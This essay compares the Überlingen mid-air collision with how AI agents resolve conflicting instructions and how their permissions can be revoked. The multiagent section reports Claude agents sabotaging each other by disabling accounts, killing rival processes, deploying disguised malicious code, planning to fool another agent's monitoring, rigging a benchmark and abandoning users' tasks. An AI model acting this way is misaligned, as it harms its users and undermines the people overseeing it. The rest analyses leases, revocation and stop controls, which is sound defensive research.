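The main telephone lines were off too, and the backup system had a fault. Controllers in Karlsruhe, who were watching the same aircraft, received their own conflict alert more than two minutes before the collision. They tried eleven times to reach Zurich and failed. The regulations did not let them instruct aircraft outside their area without first consulting the responsible controller, so the only people on the ground who had noticed the danger in time had no authority to direct the two crews. The Karlsruhe controllers could in theory have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the BFU thought they were right not to, because it would have caused confusion and perhaps neither crew was listening. That seems reasonable, since a broadcast could have added a third set of orders.

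### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

When TCAS computers on two aircraft detect each other, they have to select one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. Each computer transmits its intended direction by radio. Usually one transmits first, and the other selects the opposite direction. If both transmit the same direction at once, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher permanent address switches direction.

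At Überlingen, the two aircraft's computers picked opposite directions. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so sending it down and the Tupolev up kept their paths from crossing. If both computers had picked the same direction, the Boeing would have switched, because its address (894012) was higher than the Tupolev's (154F38). The addresses are in base 16, where letters stand for the digits above 9.

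Two aircraft, like two servers, cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote. They don't need to, because it makes little difference which one climbs as long as the other descends. The rule can be arbitrary if both sides use the same one. Under Russia's rules of the air, pilots were to descend if the other aircraft was on their left and climb if it was on their right. That would have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up, the reverse of the TCAS instructions, but either arrangement would have separated them. However, German rules applied, and the BFU considered right-of-way rules irrelevant in practice because at night neither crew could judge the other's path by eye.

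### Why the onboard order prevails

In 2002 crews had no clear rule for what to do when TCAS contradicted a controller. The procedures of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, allowed pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority". A technical annex to ICAO's rules prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but crews would not look there for instructions. The Tupolev's manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important way to avoid collisions and listed responses to TCAS orders as recommendations, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against those orders. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, then said that pilots must follow TCAS orders.

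Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after its order. ICAO gave TCAS precedence, and a crew must now follow a TCAS order even when it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

One reason is that the onboard data are fresher. TCAS recalculated every second, while Zurich's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. The aircraft were closing at about 365 metres a second, so they came about 4.4 kilometres closer between radar updates. In the last message to the Tupolev, the controller said the Boeing was to the right at 36,000 feet, but it was to the left and already several hundred feet lower.

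TCAS also coordinates its orders between the two aircraft, so a pilot told to climb can expect that the other crew has been told to descend. The controller's instruction gave no such assurance, because he had spoken to only one crew and his instruction was not an input to the other aircraft's TCAS.

The BFU also argued that TCAS gives an order only after other ways of keeping aircraft apart have failed or proved insufficient, so by then there may be no time to ask the controller which order is right.

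Under ICAO's procedures, authority already passed from controller to crew once a pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre. The controller was then not to alter the aircraft's flight path, and was no longer responsible for separation until the aircraft returned to its clearance. But this handover depended on the pilot's report, which never got through. A precedence rule that every crew learns before take-off still works when the radio is blocked, just as a rule installed in both warehouse servers still works when the cable is cut.

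### Reversing an order that one crew ignores

TCAS could already reverse its orders in 2002, but only under strict conditions. At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first order, and at least four had to remain. The aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction, and the reversal had to be expected to keep them farther apart than the original order would. These limits were meant to prevent frequent changes that would make pilots distrust the system.

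The two aircraft descended at nearly the same height over Überlingen, and were less than 100 feet apart vertically eight seconds before impact. The conditions for reversing the orders were never met, so TCAS only strengthened the order it had already given each crew. When the Boeing's crew obeyed, the height difference shrank. The logic could handle a disobedient crew whose aircraft had moved well above or below the other, but not one whose aircraft stayed at nearly the same height.

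Engineers had developed a change to TCAS for this situation before the accident. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the collision with the change installed and found that TCAS would have reversed its orders, instructing the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev, which was already descending, to descend. The aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had responded. TCAS version 7.1 later included improved reversal logic for cases where one crew does not comply.

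ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, replaces much of this hand-written logic with advice that engineers compute in advance. They start with a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and assign costs to collisions, unnecessary orders and reversals. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the expected cost of each possible order in each situation:

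J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min J(s′, a′)

Here s is the situation, a is the order (which may be no order), and c is the order's immediate cost. P is the probability that the situation becomes s′ a moment later, and the last term is the cost of the best order available then. The results go into a table. In flight, the onboard computer estimates the current situation from imperfect measurements and looks up the lowest-cost order.

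Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an order carries a penalty of 10. Ordering a climb is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a collision by more than one in a thousand. The same trade-off determines when the warehouse robot should stop, except that ACAS X also counts the value of waiting a second for better information. The advice is only as good as the model and the penalties, and the pilots must still follow it.

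### Where fixed precedence stops working

TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. If the other aircraft has a transponder but no TCAS, only the crew with TCAS receives an order. The controller might then send the other aircraft in the same direction, and the two could collide even though both crews had obeyed the rule. This could realistically happen. Each aircraft at Überlingen carried a single TCAS unit with no backup, and the rules allowed an airline to keep flying for up to ten days with a failed one. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights at the time. In such cases safety again depends on the controller learning of the TCAS order, so the BFU also recommended developing a way to transmit these orders to the ground automatically.

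Compliance depends on training as well as on a clear rule. The Tupolev's pilots had completed TCAS courses but had never practised in a suitable simulator, and their airline said they had never experienced a real TCAS event. In the first half of 2002, the commander had made 12 flights outside Russia in TCAS-equipped aircraft, and the instructor had made four. The BFU asked ICAO to audit whether crews everywhere responded consistently to TCAS, because a crew that obeys it is fully protected only if the other crew obeys too.

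Exceptions weaken that assurance. American guidance in 2001 let a crew disregard an order if they definitely saw the other aircraft and were sure of staying clear of it. The Tupolev's crew had probably seen the Boeing's lights, but they could not judge its height or path in the dark, and one of them remarked that it would pass beneath them.

TCAS takes precedence over the controller only for a narrow task. It orders climbs and descents but never turns, and it stops giving orders close to the ground. The Tupolev's manual gave the separate ground-proximity warning priority over TCAS, because a descent to avoid another aircraft could fly the plane into a hillside. TCAS also does not have the wider traffic plan that the controller needs to keep aircraft apart. Its authority therefore ends when it announces "clear of conflict". The crew then returns to the controller's clearance, and the controller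 becomes responsible again after acknowledging their report.

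## AI agents given conflicting instructions

The TCAS computers above Überlingen chose opposite directions because both followed the same rule. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, may share a machine or a codebase without a shared rule for resolving conflicts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested agents in this situation and published the results in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

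In each run, three copies of one Claude model worked from separate virtual machines on an application's Python backend, which was stored on a fourth. The researchers told one copy to rewrite the backend in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. The researchers did 120 runs per model and observed each for four hours.

### Three agents and one program

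Every model tested soon treated the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring would leave it alone. Like a server that hears nothing from its partner, an agent whose work keeps disappearing can't easily tell why, because a colleague with different orders, a faulty script and an attacker can all leave similar traces.

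Anthropic classed a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all of them agreed on a resolution. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. But in some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and joined a truce. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can resort to force sooner.

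In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in writing and asked for a human to intervene. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to compare how fast the application ran in each language. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others while probably favouring Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents then conceded and abandoned the tasks their users had given them. The agents had no authority to choose the language, even though a manager might also have picked Rust.

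The runs that ended in passivity point to a risk of stopping by default. If two agents withdraw because they are unsure and the third carries on, the third decides what happens to the program. More generally, when several controllers can act and nobody has settled which is in charge, a rule of "stop when in doubt" gives control to the least doubtful controller, whether or not it should be in charge.

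These results cannot show how often such conflicts occur. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use but cited no specific case, as the commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes. The researchers deliberately set contradictory tasks and gave the agents administrator access to the shared machine, two conditions that, according to the commentary, rarely coincide in normal use. The agents were also all versions of Claude.

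Administrator access weakens the remedies that work for servers. A lease on the right to change the program would have let only one agent deploy at a time, but an agent with full control of the machine could have deleted the lease. Similarly, fencing tokens would not protect the warehouse robot if North could log in and switch off the check on them. *The Agents Called a Truce* therefore argues for limits the agents cannot change, including no administrator rights for workers and an outside power to halt them. Another of Anthropic's experiments supports this. Researchers asked groups of agents to build a computer game, and in some groups they named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. This made little difference to the results, which the commentary attributes to the chief executive having no power to cancel work or control budgets.

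Copies of one model may also struggle to break a tie. TCAS can break ties because every transponder has a different address. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their branch of the code the same name. In a test with a shared job queue and no other way to coordinate, agents began checking the queue 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them. If such agents all back off and try again later, they may well return at the same moment, so a tie-breaking rule needs to use something that differs between them, such as a serial number.

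### How developers rank instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level instructions rank next, followed by those of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. Quoted text and tool output have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. The model is supposed to gather every instruction that might apply, then drop any that conflicts with a higher-ranking one, looks mistaken, or has been superseded by a later message at the same level.

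The rule that a later message overrides an earlier one suits one person who changes their mind. It works only within a single conversation where the order of the messages is visible. In Anthropic's experiment, each agent had one task, and no conversation contained a contradiction. Claude does not follow OpenAI's rules, but even if it had, their ranking of instructions would not have applied. Under those rules, a message from a rival agent would normally have had no authority either, so no agent could have released another from its task.

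When two root rules conflict, the 2025 version tells the model to "default to inaction". This usually works because root rules are mostly prohibitions, and an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. It works less well if one of the rules requires action, or if the agent is halfway through a job that is dangerous to leave unfinished.

When lower-level instructions are unclear, OpenAI prefers that the agent make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where needed. An agent that acts in the world should keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low. If an instruction looks mistaken or its origin is uncertain, the agent should ask before doing anything with serious consequences. It must also keep to an agreed scope, which only the original user or developer can widen. In OpenAI's example, an agent that books a business trip to London proposes limits of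 $4,000 and 24 hours. An agent that cannot finish within its scope should notify the user and seek approval. Under these rules, the losers of the language contest should have reported back before conceding.

Every scope also needs a shutdown timer. When the timer expires, the agent stops until somebody confirms a new one. OpenAI also wants agents to prepare for a sudden stop before they take an irreversible step, for example by backing up data, doing a trial run and recording how to reverse their actions. This preparation seems as important as the timer, since a timer that expires halfway through a data transfer can leave two incomplete copies.

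OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision updated the chain of command and added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. The revision also moved the control of side effects from the root level, where nobody could override it, to the user level. The 2025 version let users and developers explicitly override user-level defaults, so customers now seem to have more room to let an agent accept disruption. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI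 acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then to users, though this is not a strict ranking. If two operator instructions conflict and one is more cautious, Claude should lean towards the cautious one. Operators can also divide authority among users, so that one decides on design and another on resources. The preference for caution cannot settle a dispute over whether to use Rust or Go, because neither is more cautious. Dividing authority could settle it only if someone had said beforehand who chooses the language.

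Neither company treats refusal as automatically safe. OpenAI's 2025 version tells the model to refuse only when the chain of command requires it. Anthropic's constitution treats unhelpfulness as a real drawback. Refusing always satisfies the constitution's absolute prohibitions, but it may still be the wrong choice for other reasons. On long tasks, the constitution advises Claude to look for ways to avoid delays, such as asking a question and continuing with reversible work while it waits. A pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive step.

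### When nobody answers

Asking does not replace a default action, because something has to happen while the agent waits, and again if no answer comes. Take the earlier symbols, where p is the chance that continuing is wrong, C the loss from wrongly continuing and S the loss from wrongly stopping. Without help, the agent's best choice has an expected loss D, the smaller of pC and (1 − p)S. Let W be the loss from waiting and q the chance that an answer arrives in time and settles the matter. If the agent falls back on its own best choice when no answer comes, asking has an expected loss of

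W + (1 − q)D,

so it is worthwhile only when W < qD.

Suppose an agent is unsure at three in the morning whether to continue a database migration, with p at 20%, C at 100 and S at 40. Continuing has an expected loss of 20 and stopping has one of 32, so D is 20. If waiting an hour for an answer adds 5 to the loss, asking lowers the expected loss only when the chance of an answer exceeds one in four. During a network partition that chance is zero, so asking raises the expected loss from 20 to 25. The agent cannot tell whether the link is down, the engineer is asleep or the reply is on its way. Somebody therefore has to choose beforehand how long the agent should wait and what it should do by default when that time runs out.

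If an approval arrives after six hours, other agents may also have changed the program in the meantime. Amazon's slow Enactor similarly relied on a check that was no longer valid. An approval should therefore state which version it covers and when it expires.

Even a quick answer may not help if it comes from the wrong person. If each of the three coding agents asked its own user whether to go on, all three users might approve, and the conflict would continue. The agents have to describe the conflict to someone with authority over the shared program.

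### Agents that manage a network

Telephone and data networks already use many automated controllers, and network engineers have studied such conflicts for years. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) applies this work to AI agents. It is a conceptual survey without experiments. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and it expires in December 2026.

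The three migrations resemble what the paper calls a hard contradiction. In its example, one instruction caps the traffic through a mobile-phone cell below 5 megabits a second, and another requires more than 8 from the same cell. An inspector who sees both can refuse one, return it to its owner or apply a priority rule. Ordering conflicts, in which the result depends on which agent acts first, require the agents to take turns. Soft contradictions, such as a minimum bandwidth against a maximum cost, are more common, and nobody may know in advance whether both limits can be met.

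The hardest conflicts appear only once the system is running. One agent may tilt an antenna to improve coverage while another undoes the benefit by saving power. In the draft's longer example, several control programs are increasing the capacity of one slice, a share of the network reserved for a particular service:

1. The radio program reacts within a fraction of a second and takes capacity from a neighbouring slice.
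2. The transport program needs seconds to minutes, so its new settings are not yet in force.
3. The admission program is already letting in users up to the new, higher limit.
4. The neighbouring slice misses its target for delay, although each program has done its own job correctly.

If the radio program detected the problem and stopped, the neighbouring slice would stay short of capacity. Janz and colleagues recommend fixed rules that exclude unsafe actions, a method for choosing among the rest, and a test of each candidate action on a simulated copy of the network. If something still goes wrong, they propose returning to the last configuration known to be good and paging an operator.

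Their fallback of rolling back the change and paging the operator is better than freezing a half-finished change, but it also depends on contact. A rollback must reach every affected device, and the other programs have to stop making changes while it happens. The old configuration may not have room for users admitted under the higher limit. If the page to the operator travels over the damaged network, it may not arrive.

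The draft also criticises a proposed IETF design for AI network agents, which defines how they communicate but barely covers conflicts between them. The draft proposes placing each agent inside the management domain that holds the authoritative record of the network. This would give one body authority over most disputes, but agents in different domains would still need a way to settle theirs.

### Doing nothing as a mathematical baseline

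AI safety researchers have tried to define "leaving things alone" precisely enough to train agents that avoid side effects, meaning damage that their goal does not require. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. The penalty compares the actual state s with a baseline state b:

d(s, b) = (1/N) Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0).

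Here x runs over all N possible states, and R, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the agent can reach x from its current state. Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

An agent penalized for changing its environment behaves differently depending on the baseline used to measure change. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes other people make, so it has a reason to prevent them, even when someone is only eating a meal. If the baseline is the state that would exist had the agent done nothing from the beginning, the agent may have a reason to undo its own work. For example, an agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks can collect the reward, then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent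 had done nothing. A stepwise baseline avoids this by starting from the present state and comparing the latest action with doing nothing at that step alone. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back no longer reduces the penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, also compare each action with inaction. They measure how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, which can be randomly generated:

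Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ is the reward the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, because the two Qᵢ terms are then identical. The penalty counts gains in expected reward as well as losses, which discourages an agent from acquiring power it does not need. Such a penalty might have discouraged the coding agents from locking one another out.

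That is a serious weakness in a moving car. Suppose ∅ means no new control input, so the wheel and the speed stay as they are, and the car will leave the road at a bend unless it steers now. Take a single extra goal, reaching the next town, worth 0.9 if the car steers and 0 if it does not. Steering then has a penalty of 0.9 and doing nothing has none. If staying on the road earns a reward of 1 and leaving it earns 0, and the designer multiplies the penalty by a weight λ, the car steers only when

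1 − 0.9λ > 0, that is, when λ < 1.11.

A designer who raises λ above that to make the car more cautious gets one that prefers to crash.

Krakovna and colleagues count only losses of reachable states, which removes the penalty for steering but also leaves some other damage unpenalized. Suppose the car can turn smoothly or brake so hard that it breaks its cargo, and the crash would have broken the cargo too. Of 100 possible states, 5 are reachable from the wreck, 50 after the hard braking and 90 after the smooth turn. If those 5 states are still reachable after either manoeuvre, neither loses anything compared with the wreck. Both then have a penalty of zero, so the penalty gives the car no reason to protect its cargo.

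Researchers have also extended the comparison between acting and doing nothing by adding many steps of doing nothing afterwards, to catch damage that appears later. On a winding road, this compares a car that steers once and then does nothing with a car that does nothing from the start. Both crash, though the car that steered crashes a bend later, so the comparison helps little in judging whether steering was right.

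Another fix is to replace ∅ with a fallback such as slowing down and pulling over. This gives the comparison a sensible reference point in the car, but somebody has to design a routine that is safe in tunnels and on level crossings as well as on open roads. The penalty would also exclude any harm that the fallback would have caused.

### Deferring to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent that does not depend on a chosen baseline. The agent keeps a set of plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model in which that plan turns out worst. A parameter sets how many models the agent considers, and therefore how pessimistic it is. Because such an agent would seldom try anything new, it can hand a decision to a mentor and learn from what the mentor does.

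"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will with high probability not cause an event that has never happened before. The agent can defer to a mentor, but the chance that it does so falls towards zero, and its performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's. These guarantees apply to an idealised agent, not a practical program. They do not rule out the agent repeating harm that already happened while the mentor was in charge.

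The mentor also has to be available when the agent defers. If a remote driver needs ten seconds to respond and the car will reach a bend in two, the car needs a default action until the driver responds. Losing contact may make the problem worse, because an agent that has rarely been offline has little experience to draw on, and its models' predictions may differ most when it cannot get help. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be a policy already known to be safe instead of a person. A machine can store such a policy on board and use it when the link fails, but its designers then have to establish that the policy is safe when the machine receives no outside information.

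## AI agents cut off from the service that authorises them

Suppose a company's AI agent updates customer records. An authorisation service issued its permission at nine o'clock, and the database accepts any request that carries it. At noon the owner discovers that an attacker has hijacked the agent and withdraws the permission. If the agent has lost contact with everything, the withdrawal is not urgent, because the agent's requests cannot reach the database. The dangerous case is a partial break, in which the agent and the database can reach each other but neither can reach the authorisation service. The database then keeps accepting the permission, which was genuine when issued, because it cannot receive notice of the withdrawal.

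Keeping access for too long is a worse problem with agents than with people because agents make requests faster. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) compares a person who makes one request a second with an agent that makes 100. If each keeps access for a minute too long, the person makes 60 unauthorised requests and the agent makes 6,000.

The service cannot rely on messages to withdraw every permission immediately, because some agents may be unreachable. Recent designs therefore build on the idea behind leases, that a permission should expire without any message. The 2026 proposals discussed below are all preprints, released without peer review, and some come from companies that develop the systems they describe.

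### Heartbeats and leases

An agent often hands part of its job to a second agent, along with a permission for that part. In one design, the first agent sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and the second agent's permission lapses when the heartbeats stop. Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that these heartbeats limit how long authority lasts after the loss of a controller.

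The delays can add up along a chain of agents. Suppose each permission lasts ten seconds after the last heartbeat, and each agent keeps sending heartbeats to the next until its own permission lapses. If the owner loses contact with the first of three agents, the first stops after ten seconds, the second after 20 and the third after 30. At 50 actions a second, the third agent could take 1,500 actions before stopping, instead of 500. Passing the original expiry time down the chain prevents this, because no child's permission can then outlast its parent's. It also prevents a hijacked parent from keeping its children running indefinitely by sending them heartbeats.

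Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, describes a system in which the heartbeats travel the other way. The machine running the agent sends them, and a group of coordinators answers each one with a lease. Metere's company, Enclawed, built the system for agents that launch jobs on supercomputers. In the tests there were four coordinators, and three had to approve every lease. The machine works out on its own clock when the lease ends:

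expiry = time it sent the heartbeat + length of the lease − safety margin.

As in the warehouse, counting from the moment of sending makes the holder give up first.

A supervisor program running alongside the agent checks the lease ten times a second. It freezes the agent when the lease runs out and lets it continue when a new one arrives. If the coordinators expel the machine, or its security device reports tampering, the supervisor kills the agent.

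Metere tested this with 16 agents, each using a small language model to launch its own physics simulation. The leases lasted ten seconds. When Metere shut down two of the four coordinators, all 16 agents and the four simulations then running froze 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later. They resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted, and every agent finished its run. The tests used working software, but all of it ran on one computer, so they provide little evidence about the effects of delays and partial failures on a real network.

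The system also expels machines that have not renewed a lease for a long time. It measures that time by counting entries in the coordinators' shared record. The record stops growing when too few coordinators are available, so a long outage does not lead to mass expulsion. Renewing many leases at once can still cause problems, as it did at Amazon. In another run, about 28 processes renewed together through one signing device that could handle about 20 signatures a second, and eight of them paused for about a second.

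### Counting actions instead of seconds

Let v be the number of actions an agent takes each second and T the life of its permission in seconds. If the owner withdraws the permission just after the service has issued it, and the agent never hears, the agent can take up to

v × T

unauthorised actions. At 50 actions a second, a 60-second permission allows up to 3,000. Parakhin proposes limiting the number of actions instead. A permission for n actions allows at most n unauthorised ones at any speed, so a 20-action permission allows at most 20.

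If the agent has already used k of its n actions when the owner withdraws the permission, it can take only n − k more before it has to ask for a new permission, which the service refuses. If a network partition keeps the request from arriving, the agent gets no new permission either, so the limit holds whether or not the agent and the service can communicate.

An agent that must renew its authorisation after every 20 actions needs more frequent contact with the service. At 50 actions a second, it reaches that limit in 0.4 seconds, so it needs 150 renewals a minute instead of one, and a half-second break in the network stops it. Parakhin estimates that if each authorisation allows n actions, one operation in n needs a renewal, or 2% when n is 50 and 10% when n is 10.

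Slow agents have the opposite problem, because one that acts once an hour could keep a 20-action permission for 20 hours after its owner withdrew it. A permission with both limits allows at most the smaller of n and v × T actions. With limits of 20 actions and 60 seconds, the time limit is stricter for any agent that acts less than once every three seconds. Parakhin assigns the two limits to different kinds of agent, but there seems little reason not to use both together.

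Parakhin compared four methods in computer simulations, which advance in steps called ticks. There were three scenarios, with ten runs of each method in each:

- In the first, one agent took 100 actions per tick, and the owner withdrew its permission at the start. The time limit was 60 ticks and the action limit 50.
- In the second, ten agents in a three-level chain of delegation each had a 50% chance of acting in any tick. The withdrawal came at tick 100, with limits of 120 ticks and 60 actions.
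- In the third, five agents began behaving abnormally at tick 50, at up to 12 actions per tick, and a monitoring program withdrew their permissions. The limits were 3,000 ticks and 100 actions.

| Method | Upper limit on unauthorised actions | One fast agent | Chain of ten | Sudden burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the withdrawal at once | v × network delay | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Check at intervals | v × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
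| Time limit | v × T | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Action limit | n | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The figures are average numbers of unauthorised actions. The single fast agent took 1/120 as many under the action limit as under the time limit. Every run gave exactly the predicted number, but the scenario had no random element, so this mostly confirms that the program implements the formulas.

The other scenarios are less favourable to action limits than Parakhin's headline figures suggest. In the chain, the action limit did slightly worse than the time limit. An agent that acts every second tick takes about 120 ticks to use 60 actions, so the two limits were nearly equal. The time limit also benefited because the permissions were withdrawn only 20 ticks before they would have expired anyway. In the burst, Parakhin reports a 184-fold improvement over the time limit, but the time limit was ten times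 as long as the simulation, so no permission could expire. Checking at intervals also did better than the action limit in the burst.

The simulated agents enforced their own action limits by counting their remaining actions and asking for renewal at zero. A hijacked agent could skip both steps, so in practice the database or a gateway in front of it would have to keep the count. If three databases counted separately during a partition, a 20-action permission could allow 60 actions. The limit also applies to each permission separately, so an agent with five such permissions could take 100 actions.

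The count also doesn't reflect what each action does. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the n most harmful actions, and one of 20 permitted actions could be deleting the database. It is sensible to require fresh approval each time for actions like that. Parakhin adds that withdrawing a permission doesn't remove what the agent has already learned from records it read.

### Gateways that refuse when their information is old

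Another approach is to give the agent no usable permission of its own. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design that its authors built and tested, in which an agent must first propose any change to a company's cloud systems. If an approval service accepts the proposal, the agent receives a signed certificate for that one change. The agent presents the certificate to a gateway, which He and Yu call a broker, and the gateway makes the change with a temporary credential. The cloud systems must refuse changes from any other source, because otherwise the agent could bypass the gateway.

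Before acting, the gateway checks that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has used the certificate before, and that the target has not changed too much since the approval. The gateway also compares two numbers. Each certificate carries the value that a central counter had at the time of approval, and the certificate is valid only if

counter value on the certificate = counter value now.

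The operator withdraws approvals by raising the counter, which avoids long lists of cancelled certificates. But the counter covers the whole system, so withdrawing one certificate cancels all the other pending ones too, and their holders must apply again.

The gateway fetches the current counter value every five seconds and treats each value as valid for five seconds. If it cannot get a newer one, it refuses every certificate, as it would if the operator had raised the counter. This rule is fail-closed, with a grace period so short that one failed request leaves the gateway without a current value unless another request succeeds.

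He and Yu ran three copies of the gateway on Amazon's cloud and measured the time from raising the counter until all requests were refused. It averaged 2.6 seconds and never exceeded 5.2. In normal operation, the checks and temporary credentials added 28 milliseconds to a typical change in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, and 137 milliseconds to a firewall change at Amazon. He and Yu measured these delays on real services but simulated the network partition in a test program. The gateway refused all 1,000 test requests once its last answer had expired. An attacker who already holds unused certificates can therefore gain up to five seconds by cutting the link.

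A credential that the gateway has already obtained can last longer than that. Amazon's temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes, and raising the counter does not end them early. In He and Yu's design, each credential is limited to a particular action and resource, and stays inside the gateway where possible. If one leaked, its holder could still repeat that action for up to 15 minutes. The Kubernetes credentials last 60 seconds.

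### When only one of two parents withdraws

An agent may have permission from more than one parent agent. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent have both authorised the same assistant, which has passed some of its work to a helper. If the scheduling agent withdraws its permission, the assistant should normally keep working for the billing agent. A rule that stops the assistant and every agent below it whenever one parent withdraws permission would interrupt legitimate work.

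Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should stop, assuming that either parent's permission is sufficient. Write G for the whole network of delegations and reach(G) for the agents that an unbroken chain of delegations connects to an original owner. If somebody withdraws delegation e, the agents that lose their authority are

reach(G) − reach(G without e),

meaning those that had a chain before the withdrawal and have none after it. In the example, both the assistant and the helper still have a chain through the billing agent, so nobody has to stop.

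Liu and colleagues tested the rule on LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, then replayed 1,960 withdrawals. In 320 of these, the agent had another parent. The rule kept it working every time, while the simpler rule of stopping everything below the withdrawn delegation wrongly stopped it every time. A third rule looked only at agents run by the same organisation. In all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed an organisational boundary, it left running at least one agent that should have stopped. The software was real, but the workflows were controlled and the 20 repetitions were nearly identical, so the results show how the rules behave but don't measure how often companies would meet the problem.

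If both of the assistant's parents withdraw approval at the same time and the system handles each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the other parent still approves, and the assistant carries on without authority. Liu and colleagues sampled nearly 40,000 groups of two to four simultaneous withdrawals in random networks. Handling them one at a time missed at least one agent that had lost its authority in about 21% of cases. The system can avoid this by removing all the withdrawn delegations together and then checking which agents are still connected.

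Even a system that does this can go wrong during a partition. If the scheduling agent's withdrawal arrives but the break blocks the billing agent's, the billing agent's permission still appears valid, so the system keeps the assistant running. Liu and colleagues leave the delivery of withdrawals to other mechanisms, but suggest allowing for v × (T + d) unauthorised actions, where v is the number of actions per second, T is how long a permission lasts and d is how long a withdrawal takes to arrive. With 50 actions a second, a 60-second permission and a two-second delay, that is 3,100 actions. Each parent's permission therefore needs its own expiry, because the one that still appears valid may already have been withdrawn.

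The rule would be wrong for a payment that needs two approvals, because withdrawing either one should stop the payment. Liu and colleagues say such policies need a different formula.

The assistant may also have a half-finished job for the parent that withdrew. Zhu and Wang argue that it should not simply finish that job under the other parent's permission. Their protocol records whose authority each piece of work depends on. Work can move to another parent's authority only through a recorded step that shows the other permission is sufficient by itself.

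### Stop commands and work already under way

A stop command can reach an agent and still not halt an action the agent has already started. Two common standards, the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and A2A for passing tasks between agents, treat cancellation as a request. An acknowledgement means the other side has accepted the request or tried to act on it, but some of the work may still be running.

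Zhu and Wang describe how an agent's work can continue even when every local sign indicates a successful stop. An agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its controller then cancels the task, receives an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's credential and sees the process exit. But the queue accepted the message before the cancellation, so another worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a purchase.

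They cite an earlier study of stop controls in agent frameworks, which found that such failures do occur. The failures included actions that ran again, as well as "cancellation orphans" and "timeout zombies", which are apparently tasks that keep running after they are cancelled or their time limit expires. The study concluded that something outside the agent's own software must enforce a stop.

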